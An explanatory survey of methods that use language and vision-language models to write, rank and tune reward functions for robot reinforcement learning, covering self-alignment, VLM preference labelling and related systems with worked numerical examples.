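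Training runs still take hours, even with stronger models. Based on the BIRD figures, a search takes about 7.5 hours on one H200 GPU for an assistive task such as feeding a person, and about 24 hours for a walking or crawling humanoid. The model calls added about 1.5 million tokens per search. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids these training runs by having a coding agent rewrite the robot's controller after each attempt, with no reinforcement learning. It is much faster but has lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

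### Can the search do without a human-written metric?

A few systems replace the metric with a model that watches the robot. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each trained policy and scores every subtask from 0 to 1 with a written explanation. The method, RDA, selects the reward with the highest average score, without using a success rate, and uses the explanations to guide the next revision.

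One task tells a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package, which satisfies a metric that checks only where the package ends up. RDA's early policy also got the package to the goal, but the robot did it by leaning on the package with its torso. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and changed the code so that moving the package forward earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's scored 0.47, while Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction-following scores and no people graded the videos, so the scores show only that policies shaped by one model's judgement were rated well by another model.

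The BIRD experiments provide a more independent test, using two versions of a new method that differ only in how they rank rewards. ERA-S uses the benchmark's own success flag or expert reward, while ERA-U uses Claude Opus 5's rating of the video together with some simulator readings. Over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, ahead of all six published methods. A search can therefore do very well without seeing a human-written metric. The metric did influence ERA-U's design, because the researchers chose its features using success rates on four tasks, but the ranking stayed the same when they left those tasks out.

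Model judges have trouble assessing things a camera doesn't show, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's skin. They were also least accurate on good policies. For clips with high benchmark scores, Claude's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the human raters' differed by about 0.23. A search that relies on such a judge may struggle to tell a good policy from a very good one. Human-written metrics also miss things. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the full benchmark reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could earn a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards.

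Some tasks have no good metric. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is true of a racing game where the goal is to win while driving fairly. Its system has a VLM compare every pair of newly trained drivers and keeps the best. It also uses the stored comparisons to discard unpromising rewards before training, much as CARD does with success flags. The system doesn't need a metric, but it still uses human feedback, because a person comments on the best driver after each round.

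In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent can revise the motion a robot imitates as well as the reward. GPT-6 Astra first designs a reference motion, then a reward for imitating it. After watching the trained policy, it judges whether the behaviour is good enough, without a fixed metric, and can revise either the motion or the reward. Each task allows at most three training runs. The 19 tasks include a handstand by a gorilla-shaped robot, which the model largely designed and the researchers built. Some of the learned behaviours ran on the physical robot.

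In a study with 57 people, this method received an average rating of 3.97, compared with 2.10 for a small-budget search in the style of Eureka. Policies that imitated the unrevised first reference motion scored 3.60, so most of the improvement came from specifying the movement in advance and the rest from revising it after training.

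## Can a model's own rankings correct the numbers in its reward?

Eureka and its successors correct a bad number in a reward by having the language model write another reward and training another policy on it. Self-alignment keeps the first reward code and fits its numbers to comparison labels. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward model in much the same way, but in self-alignment the labels come from the language model that wrote the code. Zeng and Xu tried self-alignment on three simulated skills in 2023, and Zeng and colleagues extended it to nine tasks in 2024.

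The method depends on ranking being easier for a model than choosing a weight. Choosing a good weight for pulling a drawer requires knowing how large the other terms get in this simulator, how often a clumsy pull breaks contact, and what the current policy tends to do. General knowledge about drawers doesn't include any of this. But a model can rank an open drawer above a closed one using only the goal and two measurements. Zeng and Xu chose rankings over scores because language models reason poorly about numbers. People also compare clips more consistently than they score them.

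### Two attempts at a drawer

Suppose a model has written a reward for opening a drawer, with guessed weights of 5 for contact and 1 for pull. In attempt A, the arm holds the handle throughout but never pulls, so contact is 1.0 and pull is 0. In attempt B, the arm pulls the drawer partly open but loses its grip, so contact is 0.4 and pull is 2. The reward gives A 5 points and B 4 (5 × 0.4 + 1 × 2). When asked which attempt went better, the model picks B because the drawer is partly open.

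The reward and the ranking now disagree, and the Bradley-Terry formula measures by how much. With β = 0.9, these are the results for three pull weights:

| Pull weight | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that B is preferred | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Raising the pull weight to 3 fixes the order, and so does leaving it at 1 and cutting the contact weight below about 3.3. This one comparison isn't enough to determine which correction is better. A careless update could set the contact weight to 0, so the arm would get no reward for reaching for the handle.

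In a third attempt, C, the arm never reaches the handle and scores 0 on both terms. The model ranks A above C, and the reward already does too. If the software includes that pair in the fit, a contact weight of 0 fits the rankings less well, because A and C would then tie. Self-alignment therefore uses some pairs that the reward already ranks correctly.

### The loop

These are the steps, with the settings from Zeng and Xu's version:

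1. The model describes the skill, selects the relevant sensor readings, lists dos and don'ts, and writes the reward code. The prompt asks it to make every weight and threshold an adjustable argument and to state the widest sensible range for each.
2. The software trains a policy on this reward for 10,000 steps.
3. The latest policy makes five attempts. The software adds up to ten samples from older experience, one from each part of the reward range, so that the batch includes both good and bad behaviour.
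4. The software describes each sample in a line of text that gives the quantities the reward uses. For pushing an object, these are the distance from gripper to object, the distance from object to goal, and whether there is a collision.
5. The model lists the successful samples, groups similar failures, and ranks one failure from each group. The software ranks the same samples with the current reward.
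6. The software collects every pair on which the two rankings disagree and adds an equal number on which they agree.
7. The software adjusts the reward's numbers to fit these pairs. Training then continues from the same policy, with the rewards for stored experience recalculated.

One query can supply many labels, since a ranking of five groups contains ten pairs. Grouping the failures first means the model doesn't have to order nearly identical attempts. Zeng and Xu noticed that the model sometimes misranked samples whose numbers differed by about 0.001, which is a millimetre if the numbers are distances in metres. A millimetre hardly matters when pushing an object across a table, but it could matter a lot when fitting a peg into a hole.

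The fit can only adjust weights within the ranges the model set in the first step. For pushing, those ranges were 0.1 or higher for the reaching weight and −0.1 or lower for the collision penalty. The fit can therefore make the collision penalty larger or smaller, but it can't turn it into a reward.

### Fitting the weights

Some combinations of weights explain the labels better than others. Bayesian inference turns this into a probability for each combination, which requires dividing by a total over all the possibilities. The total is easy to compute when there are only two, as in an example from *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) where a person wants a robot to hold a cup either horizontally or vertically. If the person might want any angle, the software can't list the options, so the paper uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling. Zeng and Xu do the same because a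 weight can take any value.

Metropolis-Hastings avoids computing the total by proposing a random change to the current weights and comparing how well the old and new weights explain the labels. In the simplest version, it accepts any change that improves the fit and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the new fit divided by the old. In the drawer example, with only the label for A and B, it would always accept a change in the pull weight from 1 to 3, and would accept the reverse change about 31% of the time (0.29 / 0.94). Accepting some worse fits lets the sampler explore other combinations of weights.

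After sampling, the software adopts the new weights only if they reduce the disagreement with the model's ranking and the fit has settled. It also limits how much each number can change in one update, trying limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 in parallel. It uses the limit that removes the most disagreement, and if several tie, it picks the values closest to the current ones. This keeps the reward from changing too abruptly for the policy to follow.

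Sometimes the model's rankings agree with the reward's, but the robot still can't do the task. This is common early in training, when every attempt is bad and the reward ranks them correctly. With no disagreements to fit, the software prompts the model to identify what is blocking success and which term of the reward relates to it. The answer indicates which way to nudge the weights.

In a published example for lifting a cube, the gripper didn't touch the cube in any of the ten samples. The model's output attributed this equally to the three positive terms and recommended weights of 2, 10 and 4 for distance, contact and height, double the 1, 5 and 2 in its first draft. Doubling all three keeps their proportions the same, so the main effect relative to that draft is to halve the relative importance of the collision penalty. That may have helped if the penalty was keeping the arm away from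 the cube, but it wasn't the model's stated reason for the change.

Zeng and Xu take only the direction of the adjustment from the model. They choose the step size that improves performance most, which requires a measure of performance that doesn't come from the two rankings.

### One run in numbers

Zeng and Xu published the weights from one run in which a simulated arm learned to push a pair of scissors to a target:

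| Version | Source of the change | Reach | Push | Stay at goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| 2 | Nudge | 10.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| 3 | Fit to rankings | 9.32 | 3.16 | 5.08 | −10.71 |
| 4 | Fit to rankings | 2.05 | 12.72 | 8.01 | −14.11 |
| 5 | Fit to rankings | 2.59 | 20.92 | 9.22 | −15.99 |
| 10 | Fit to rankings | 2.48 | 21.05 | 9.31 | −15.98 |

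With the first draft of the reward, the arm didn't reach the scissors. The nudge brought it closer, and with the third version it touched them but didn't push them. Over the next two updates, the push weight rose sharply and the arm learned to push. The weights barely changed after that.

The table suggests that the rankings were partly undoing the nudge when they raised the push weight from 2.0 to 21.05, though Zeng and Xu present the rise as the rankings correcting the model's poor numbers. In the first draft, pushing already had four times the weight of reaching. The nudge reversed this, giving reaching about five times the weight of pushing. The arm began touching the scissors without pushing them only after this change. The temporary emphasis on reaching may still have been useful, because an arm has to reach an object before it can push it, and Zeng and Xu compare the shifting weights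 to a curriculum.

The published ranking from this run is also less clear evidence than it looks. The model received the final states of five attempts made under the third version of the reward. It ranked the attempt with the scissors 12.6 cm from the goal first, one at 14.0 cm second and one at 18.3 cm last. The third version's formula gives the same order, so these final states show no disagreement, although the push weight quadrupled at the next update. The disagreements must have come from other samples, or from rewards earned earlier in the attempts, which the model didn't receive.

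The fit can also increase weights when the order is already right. For the two best attempts, the rewards at the final state differ by less than 0.07, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of just 0.51. With the final weights, the same two states give 0.57. Because β is fixed, larger weights make the predicted preferences more confident and so reduce the penalty. This may explain some of the increase in the push weight, but it can't explain why that weight grew relative to the reach weight.

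### Did the corrected rewards train better robots?

In the 2023 experiments, Zeng and Xu compared self-alignment with the same model-written reward left unchanged and with a sparse reward that pays only for success. Each entry averages the training steps needed to reach 100% success over the runs that got there, out of five:

| Skill | Self-alignment | First draft left unchanged | Sparse reward |
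|---|---|---|---|
| Touch an object | 24,600 | 93,200 | 98,000 (4 of 5 runs) |
| Grasp and lift a cube | 19,000 | 45,000 (3 of 5 runs) | No run succeeded |

For pushing, which they measured by the final distance to the goal, only self-alignment learned the skill.

The differences are large, but the tasks were short and simplified. An attempt lasted 25 steps, and the gripper closed automatically when it detected contact. The reward changed only every 10,000 steps, so a typical grasping run ended after a single update. The model's published failure analysis comes from the grasping task, so nudges rather than rankings may have produced much of the gain there.

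In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested self-alignment on nine tasks in two simulators and reported consistent improvements in final performance and training speed. It also used significantly fewer tokens than a mutation-based method, which has the model repeatedly revise the reward code, as Eureka does. This makes sense, because each revision is a complete program, whereas a ranking can be as short as two lists of numbers.

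Eureka and self-alignment use computing time as well as tokens, and any comparison of their success rates would depend on how long the policies train between reward updates. Eureka starts a fresh policy for every candidate reward. If each policy trains too briefly to succeed even once, every candidate scores 0 and the search has no basis for choosing among them. Frequent updates should hurt self-alignment less, because it keeps training the same policy when the reward changes and because it can rank failures. That would be an advantage when computing time is scarce. A fair test would give both methods the same total number of simulator steps and let each divide them as its designers intended.

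### The end of an attempt is not the whole attempt

The model ranks attempts by features of their final states. Suppose one arm opens a drawer smoothly and another slams into the cabinet twice before opening the drawer by the same amount. If both arms end in the same position, the model receives the same text for both attempts. It can't rank the gentle attempt higher, even if it would do so given a description of the collisions.

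The total reward depends on the whole path because the software adds up the reward at every step. Zeng and Xu's formula therefore uses a label based on the last step to fit a sum over all 25 steps. An attempt that opens the drawer early collects the pull reward for longer than one that opens it at the last moment, but both get the same rank. Fitting the reward means dividing credit for the outcome among parts of the path, and the labels don't show how to do that.

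This makes penalties especially hard to calibrate. In the pushing example, the collision reading was false in all five final states, so ranking them gives no direct information about how bad a collision is. The collision penalty still went from −10 to about −16 during the run. It may have changed because of collisions earlier in the attempts, or it may have drifted because the rankings hardly constrain it.

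A longer text description could include the highest speed, the number of collisions or the largest force, but somebody would have to decide in advance which parts of the path matter. If the model decided, it could leave the same thing out of both the reward and the description, and the two rankings would then agree about attempts that a person would want to tell apart.

### What does agreement prove?

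When the reward and the model's ranking disagree about a pair, at least one of them is wrong. If fitting the reward's weights can't remove the disagreement, the reward probably lacks a term for something that affects the model's ranking. For example, a reward with terms only for contact and pull can't penalize slamming, whatever the weights.

Agreement between the ranking and the reward proves much less. Suppose each judges 80% of pairs correctly and they make their mistakes independently. They then agree on 68% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the software instead fits the reward until it copies the ranking exactly, they agree on every pair but are still right only 80% of the time. Self-alignment pushes the reward towards this second case, so high agreement at the end mostly shows that the fit worked. High agreement on new attempts not used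 in the fit would be somewhat stronger evidence, but only that the reward had learned the model's preferences.

The rankings weren't independent of the reward function even before the fit, because Zeng and Xu's ranking prompt begins with the reward function the model wrote earlier. In the pushing task, that function gave a bonus when the scissors were within 5 cm of the goal, and the model also used 5 cm as the definition of success when it ranked attempts. The simulator's test required 2.5 cm, so an attempt that ended 4 cm away would have met the model's definition but failed the test. The fit couldn't have corrected this, because the model had written the 5 cm directly into the code rather than making it adjustable, as the prompt had asked.

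A similar change improved the reward in the touching task, because the simulator counted any contact as a touch. The model's initial estimate for a gentle touch was 1 to 5 newtons of force. The model then classified samples with less than 1 newton as successful, and the update lowered the minimum to 0.127 newtons. With a stiff switch, accepting such light contact would teach the arm to brush against the switch without turning it on, and both the reward and the ranking would count this as success.

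Zeng and Xu explicitly assume that the model's ranking matches that of a person who knows the true goal. Neither they nor Zeng and colleagues measured how often this is true. The improvement in task success is indirect evidence that the rankings were good enough on these tasks. It doesn't give an error rate, and it is weak evidence about tasks where success is harder to define than contact or distance.

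People supply a check on success that the two rankings can't. In the 2024 method, success rates from human-written tests trigger updates and stop training. The 2023 version used the model to judge whether any attempt had succeeded before requesting a nudge, but it also stopped training when the measured success rate reached 100%. Stopping then prevents a later update from spoiling a policy that works. A user without a success test would have to decide when to stop another way, such as by watching the robot. People also wrote the instruction to always penalise collisions, and in the 2023 experiments they had to step in if the first draft of the code didn't run.

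### Other ways to set the numbers

Later systems often still have a language model write the reward's structure and a separate procedure set its numbers. The closest to self-alignment is probably *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which splits the work into "reward structure evolution" and "parameter alignment optimization". It keeps a population of reward functions, so the structure can keep changing, whereas self-alignment can't change the terms in its first draft. Li, Hao and colleagues report better results than strong baselines and human-designed rewards on a range of robot tasks. Those results support treating structure and numbers as separate problems, though they don't test self-alignment itself. There doesn't seem to be a published replication of self-alignment's nine-task results, or a comparison of its rankings with people's.

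Another approach replaces the rankings with measured results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Design Process*, Yang and colleagues (2025) have a language model reason about the reward's logic and use Bayesian optimisation to set the numbers, choosing each new set of values to test from the results of earlier trials. On 35 tasks, their method found better rewards than existing methods and searched more efficiently. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the reward's terms from their numbers, which it sets with Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation doesn't need the model to rank anything, but it needs a score to optimise, so this approach again depends on the task metric.

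Some researchers still let the model propose numbers but give it more help. In *ERFSL* (2026), the software first calculates how large each term of the reward gets, so that the model can choose five sets of weights that put the terms on a similar scale. The model then suggests adjustments based on a summary of the training results, which supplies the local information that a one-shot guess lacks. *MLREF* combines the model's proposed weights with a correlation-based credit score for each term.

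If the problem is a missing term, changing the weights won't solve it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) keeps a given reward and adds a learned correction to it:

r(s) = r₀(s) + r′(s)

Here r₀ is the reward written in advance and r′ is a neural network trained on comparison labels. The method keeps the output of r′ small, which assumes that the true reward is probably close to r₀. In the drawer example, r′ could learn to penalise slamming even though the original code has no term for it. But the labels would have to come from a person or system that observed the slam. A network is also harder to inspect than two weights.

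*PROF* (2025) checks reward code against evidence from outside the model. It is designed for learning from recorded demonstrations, without access to the simulator or robot. A reward ranks highly if it gives expert attempts higher returns than both the other recorded attempts and copies of the expert attempts with random noise added. A model that misunderstood the task would have trouble passing this test, even if its judgments were consistent with each other.

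But demonstrations can miss the original mistake in the drawer example. Suppose an expert holds the handle throughout (contact 1.0) and opens the drawer fully (pull 4). With the bad weights of 5 and 1, the expert scores 9, A scores 5 and B scores 4. The reward correctly puts the expert first but still scores holding the handle above a clumsy pull. An untrained robot produces only failures, so their order matters for learning, and a ranking can add information about that order that a demonstration doesn't.

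Later work also addresses errors and conflicts in model judgements. *CoRe* (2026) uses models both to write rewards and to supply preferences, and warns that mistakes in either can carry over into the learned reward and the policy. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) deals with reward models that learn from both scores and pairwise preferences. Simply adding the preferences to the training data contradicted the scores and made performance worse, so the method edits the scores to match the preference order. Like self-alignment, it gives the comparisons priority over the numbers, so it inherits any mistakes in the comparisons.

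When to stop also remains an open question beyond self-alignment, and *R^2E* lists a principled stopping rule for reward search as future work. Self-alignment can't simply stop when the rankings agree, because they can agree while the robot still fails, which is why the method needs its nudge.

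## Can a model label comparisons in place of people?

Self-alignment uses a model's rankings to adjust a few numbers in a program. A language model or VLM can also replace the person more directly, by choosing the better clip in an otherwise unchanged loop of preference-based reinforcement learning. Nobody has to decide in advance which terms the reward should contain, so the reward can depend on anything visible in the clips, such as how neatly a cloth lies.

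The reward network must still be trained from scratch on hundreds or thousands of labels, but a language model can now supply them cheaply. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports about $2.19 in model fees for a training run with a budget of 2,000 queries. It is harder to get labels that are right often enough and whose errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

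### Comparing still images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to compare pairs of single images. The VLM first describes both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt then has it turn this description into a label, and the software drops the pair if the VLM sees no difference. Only the goal in the prompts changes from task to task, for example "to open the drawer". Asking for the label without the description lowered success on three of four tasks.

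The label budgets were as large as those in B-Pref. The three arm tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole) used up to 20,000 labels each. Balancing a pole, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water used 10,000 to 12,000 each. Cloth folding used only 500, because Gemini Pro did badly on it and the researchers had limited access to GPT-4V. On every task except cloth folding, policies trained on these labels matched or beat policies trained on a scripted teacher's labels. They did better at sweeping, possibly because the benchmark's reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require.

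Comparisons also worked better than scores on all seven tasks. When the VLM scored each image from 0 to 1, most of its scores on the drawer task were probably 0, and the reward network learned to output 0 for everything.

These results depended on careful preparation. In the arm tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object, adjusted the camera, and started the gripper close to its target. When the robot can't be seen, two attempts that leave a drawer shut look identical, however close the gripper came to the handle. The labels therefore can't be used to reward the robot for getting closer to the handle, so it has to start near enough to move the drawer by accident.

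Tu and colleagues tried the same method on the drawer with the robot visible, random starting positions and a limit of 2,000 queries to GPT-4o. The policy found the handle but almost never pulled the drawer open. Because several things changed at once, it isn't clear which one caused the failure, but the method is evidently sensitive to its setup.

The VLM's labels were more accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress. For similar images, it made more mistakes and more often gave no preference. This is a problem early in training, when nearly every attempt fails and the failures look similar.

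### Comparing coordinates

Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare clips described by numbers instead of images. Each clip lists the positions of the gripper, the object and the target at ten time steps. They first used the model's labels directly in PEBBLE to train a robot to press a button. The labels agreed with the scripted teacher's only 58.2% of the time, and the robot never learned the task.

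In one pair, the gripper drifted upwards in one clip and backwards to the left in the other. Neither movement was much use for pressing a button, and a person might not have been able to choose between them. This scripted teacher picks a winner however small the gap, so some of the "errors" are harmless disagreements about near-ties.

The researchers added two remedies. First, they asked the model each question twice, with the order of the clips swapped, and kept the label only if the model chose the same clip both times. This raised accuracy to 64.8%. In the final method, this check discarded 34% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task.

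The second remedy is to have the model generate a successful trajectory. GPT-4o-mini takes the better of the two clips and writes a new list of coordinates from the same starting position, in which the gripper moves to the button and presses it. The software records this generated trajectory as the winner of another comparison, so the reward network can learn from examples of success before the robot has produced any. The motion needn't be physically possible, because the robot never copies it and the network only uses it to learn which states are good.

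With both remedies, label accuracy on the button task reached 72.3%. The judge was still GPT-4o-mini, but the robot had improved and its attempts were easier to tell apart. Success rates on six tasks averaged 75%, ranging from 57% for pulling a handle to 89.5% for opening a door. This was comparable overall to PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, though learning was slower on some tasks. Removing the imagined trajectories reduced performance the most. Training on them alone progressed quickly at first but often became unstable later.

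An imagined trajectory is closer to a demonstration than to a comparison, and part of it comes from people, who specify in the prompt that the gripper should first move to the object and then push it. The method also needs exact object positions, which a simulator provides directly but a real robot has to measure.

### What a wrong label costs

A labeller can make random errors, which it might not repeat if it labelled the same comparison again, or systematic errors, which it would repeat every time. A model that can't see the robot, or that misunderstands the goal, makes systematic errors.

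More labels can mostly make up for random errors. If each label is independently right with probability p above 0.5, the labels still favor the better clip on average, but by a margin only 2p − 1 times as large as with perfect labels. Detecting that margin takes roughly 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels, which is about 2 times as many at 85% accuracy, 6 times at 70% and 37 times at 58.2%. So 2,000 labels at 58.2% accuracy are only about as informative as 54 perfect ones, which would explain why the robot in the first button experiment learned so little.

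Voting can remove some random errors before training. With three independent votes at 70% accuracy, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

so the majority is right about 78% of the time. Five votes give 84%. But votes use up queries that could have gone to new pairs. By the same rough rule, three labels on three different pairs are worth about 0.48 perfect labels, while one label from three votes is worth only 0.32. If fresh pairs are cheap, it is better to label more of them once.

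Errors that every vote shares don't cancel. Suppose a model is always wrong about one fifth of the pairs and right 87.5% of the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is again 70%. Three votes raise that to 77%, and no number of votes can raise it above 80%. Collecting more labels doesn't help either, because the reward network learns the same errors more precisely.

Swapping the order of the clips catches a bias toward whichever clip comes first, which repeated votes in the same order would miss. It seems to miss other systematic errors. On the button task, the check kept 63% of the pairs, and about 72% of the kept labels were right. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave the same wrong answer in both orders on roughly 18% of all pairs, although some of these were probably near-ties.

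### Combining several labellers

Another way to cancel errors is to use several different judges. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had ten copies of GPT-4o each write a program that scores a whole trajectory. The programs then label every pair, which avoids thousands of separate queries to the models. The programs used different criteria and weights, even though copies of the same model wrote them.

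The software combines the scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain evidence. For each program, it divides each clip's score by the sum of the two scores. It also leaves some belief undecided, up to 30% when the scores are equal. Suppose one program's shares are 0.9 for clip A and 0.1 for clip B, while two other programs each give 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. A majority vote would choose B, but the combined belief is about 82% for A because the first program's scores favour A much more strongly than the others favour B.

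That helps only if confident programs are usually right, and the calculation can get confidence wrong. For example, a program that gives the clips 101 and 100 points counts as almost undecided, even if one point is a decisive difference on its scale. Still, the fused scores trained better policies than majority votes did in the two tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. Three programs worked better than one, and ten better than three, but twenty did hardly better than ten, as one would expect if the programs shared some of their errors.

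Label budgets ranged from 600 for a simulated walker to 5,000 for opening a drawer. Results were similar to a scripted teacher's on most tasks, and better for pressing a button and unlocking a door. A simulated cheetah scored no higher than one trained with the scripted teacher, but it ran on both legs instead of hopping on its back leg. Another version of the method rejects programs that conflict with 15 comparisons made by a person. This helped most on the drawer and on a four-legged walking task, which the unfiltered programs had not fully solved.

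### Labels and code together

*CoRe* needs far fewer labels because a reward network doesn't have to learn the whole task. GPT-4.1 mini writes one reward as code, a network trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash's labels supplies a second, and the software adds the two together. GPT-4.1 mini writes four candidates for the code reward at a time, and the software keeps the one that best matches the labels collected so far, without training a new policy for each.

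Gemini receives three frames from each clip, along with pictures of the task before it starts and after it is finished. It chooses between the clips and estimates the progress in every frame. The network uses these estimates as a rough guide to which moments deserve credit, which a comparison alone can't provide. Across ten tasks, Gemini chose the right clip for 51.5% of pairs, the wrong one for 15.0%, and neither for the other 33.5%, so it was right 77% of the time when it chose. With single images, it chose less often and was right 73% of the time when it did.

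The arm tasks used 500 labels each, compared with 5,000 for RL-VLM-F in the same experiments. These are the average success rates over seven arm tasks:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Network trained on labels | 59% |
| Code chosen with the help of labels | 83% |
| Both | 99% |
| The benchmark's own reward | 99% |

The gap was largest for pressing a button, where the network alone succeeded 9% of the time, the code alone 59% and both together 100%. This is probably because the robot is invisible in these images too, so the labels can't reward the arm for approaching the button. Code can reward that kind of movement, and the published code for sweeping a cube, for example, includes a term for the distance between hand and cube.

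A better labeller didn't remove the need for code. On a nail-hammering task, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the network's success rate from 49% to 63%, but combining both rewards achieved at least 97% with the older models. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation opened a drawer in 90% of attempts and hammered in the nail in 80%.

Somebody still has to provide the picture of the finished task, explain the state variables, hide the robot arm and set up the camera, although *CoRe* describes this as learning "without human involvement". The search that produces the first code reward also uses a measure of task completion.

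### One judgement or three?

A walking robot has to follow its speed commands, stay level and avoid jerky movements, so an overall comparison involves a trade-off. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had GPT-5-mini compare attempts by a simulated four-legged robot on each of these qualities separately. For each attempt, the model reads six snapshots of the relevant measurements. The researchers checked different ways of asking on 100 pairs:

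| Prompts | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one answer | 63% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, repeated queries | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Chen and colleagues compared the overall answer with the full expert reward, but compared each separate answer only with the matching part of that reward. They don't report how often the three separate answers, once combined, agree with the full reward. With 100 pairs, the 63% also has a margin of error of about 9 points. The 98% for smoothness is the easiest to explain. The software had already added up the changes in the robot's joint commands, so GPT-5-mini mostly had to compare two totals.

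Separate judgements make sense anyway, because an overall judgement requires the model to trade off wobbling against extra speed, which is the problem of choosing weights again. In MAPL, people set the weights for velocity, stability and smoothness to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat and wavy ground, and raised smoothness to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles.

With 500 labelled pairs for each reward model, the policies did at least as well on all four terrains as policies trained with the expert reward, and better on some. Scores measured how closely the robot followed its commanded speed, adjusted for terrain difficulty. Policies trained with a reward program that a model wrote from the same prompts levelled off at lower scores. All the results came from simulation, with five training runs per method.

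People also chose the three criteria, and their choice greatly affected the results. In a separate test with 2,000 pairs, the robot learned almost nothing from velocity alone, and adding stability did not help. Using all three criteria nearly doubled the score of the best combination of two. Smoothness was essential despite its small weight, but giving it a large weight made the results worse.

The full prompts given to GPT-5-mini specify that the robot's body should stay 0.34 m above the ground, that forward and sideways speed count three times as much as turning, and that diagonal legs should move together. Chen and colleagues write that their criteria contain no domain-specific engineering, but these are an engineer's choices. Most could go directly into a short formula, as similar choices do in the expert reward. MAPL therefore shows that a model's labels can replace reward equations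 for qualities that people already know how to measure, but it provides much less evidence about qualities that nobody can write down.

LAPP (2025) is an earlier method that also trains robots to walk using a language model's comparisons, but with one overall label per pair. It normally adds the learned reward to a hand-designed one. Chen and colleagues removed the hand-designed part and trained LAPP's reward model on 500 pairs. The policies learned nothing useful, even though the labels were 68% accurate, slightly better than those from MAPL's own single-answer prompt. LAPP's labels may still help a robot that already has a good reward, but its published successes aren't evidence that a robot can learn to walk from such labels alone.

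### Paying for improvement

MAPL's success also depends on how it turns the learned scores into rewards. Instead of paying the robot the score σ of its current state, the software pays the change since the previous step:

r(s_t) = σ(s_t) − σ(s_{t−1})

This is a potential-difference reward, so the robot earns points when the score rises and loses them when it falls.

Suppose the robot scores 0 when it stands still and 1 when it walks at the commanded speed. An ordinary reward would give 1 for every step at that speed. The potential-difference reward gives 1 when the robot reaches that speed, 0 while it stays there, −1 if it stumbles to a halt, and 1 again when it gets back up to speed.

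If the software added up these rewards without discounting, all the scores between the first and the last would cancel, and a stumble in the middle would not lower the total. With MAPL's discount factor, γ = 0.99, recovering from a one-point drop ten steps later adds back only 0.90, so the stumble lowers the return by about 0.10. Under the ordinary reward, it would lower the return by about 9.6. Over a long run, the potential-difference return is the ordinary return multiplied by 1 − γ, minus the starting score, so both rewards favour the same behaviour.

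The advantage must therefore lie in how easily the robot learns. One plausible reason is that comparisons can't determine a reward's zero point. If the network gives every state a negative score, a robot whose attempt ends when it falls can limit its losses by falling over. If every score is positive, the robot earns points just for staying up. Taking the difference between scores cancels any constant the network adds to all of them.

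Without the potential difference, MAPL learned more slowly and did substantially worse on all four terrains. Adding the potential difference to LAPP or to the model-written program often made training stall or become unstable. So separate labels alone can't explain MAPL's lead over those methods.

Asking the model the same question several times helped little. On flat ground, one answer per ranking led to nearly the same final result as several, though learning was slightly slower at the start. With three or more queries, the learning curves were almost identical. Either the random errors were already averaging out across 500 pairs, or repeating the question doesn't fix the errors that remained.

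### People and GPT-5 on a walking robot

Few studies test both people and a model on similar questions, but Kadokawa and colleagues did so with a simulated four-legged robot. Five people each judged 105 pairs of videos, choosing the video in which the robot's body height and tilt were closer to those in a reference video. They could also answer that they couldn't decide.

For the most similar pairs, they did so about 60% of the time. People chose more often as the difference grew, and everyone always chose for the most different pairs. When people did choose, they were over 80% accurate at every level of difference. They mostly knew which questions they couldn't answer. This is useful because the software can drop an undecided pair but can't detect a wrong label.

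GPT-5 received three still frames from each video. Kadokawa and colleagues had found that VLMs rarely admit they can't decide, so the prompt told GPT-5 to estimate height and tilt in every frame and run a statistical test for a difference. Three frames per video is a very small sample for such a test. They then used GPT-5's labels for training, with up to 1,000 queries per run:

| Source of the pairs | Undecided | Accuracy when decided | Final posture error |
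|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 46.9% | 61.9% | 0.318 |
| DAPPER | 23.6% | 84.7% | 0.005 |

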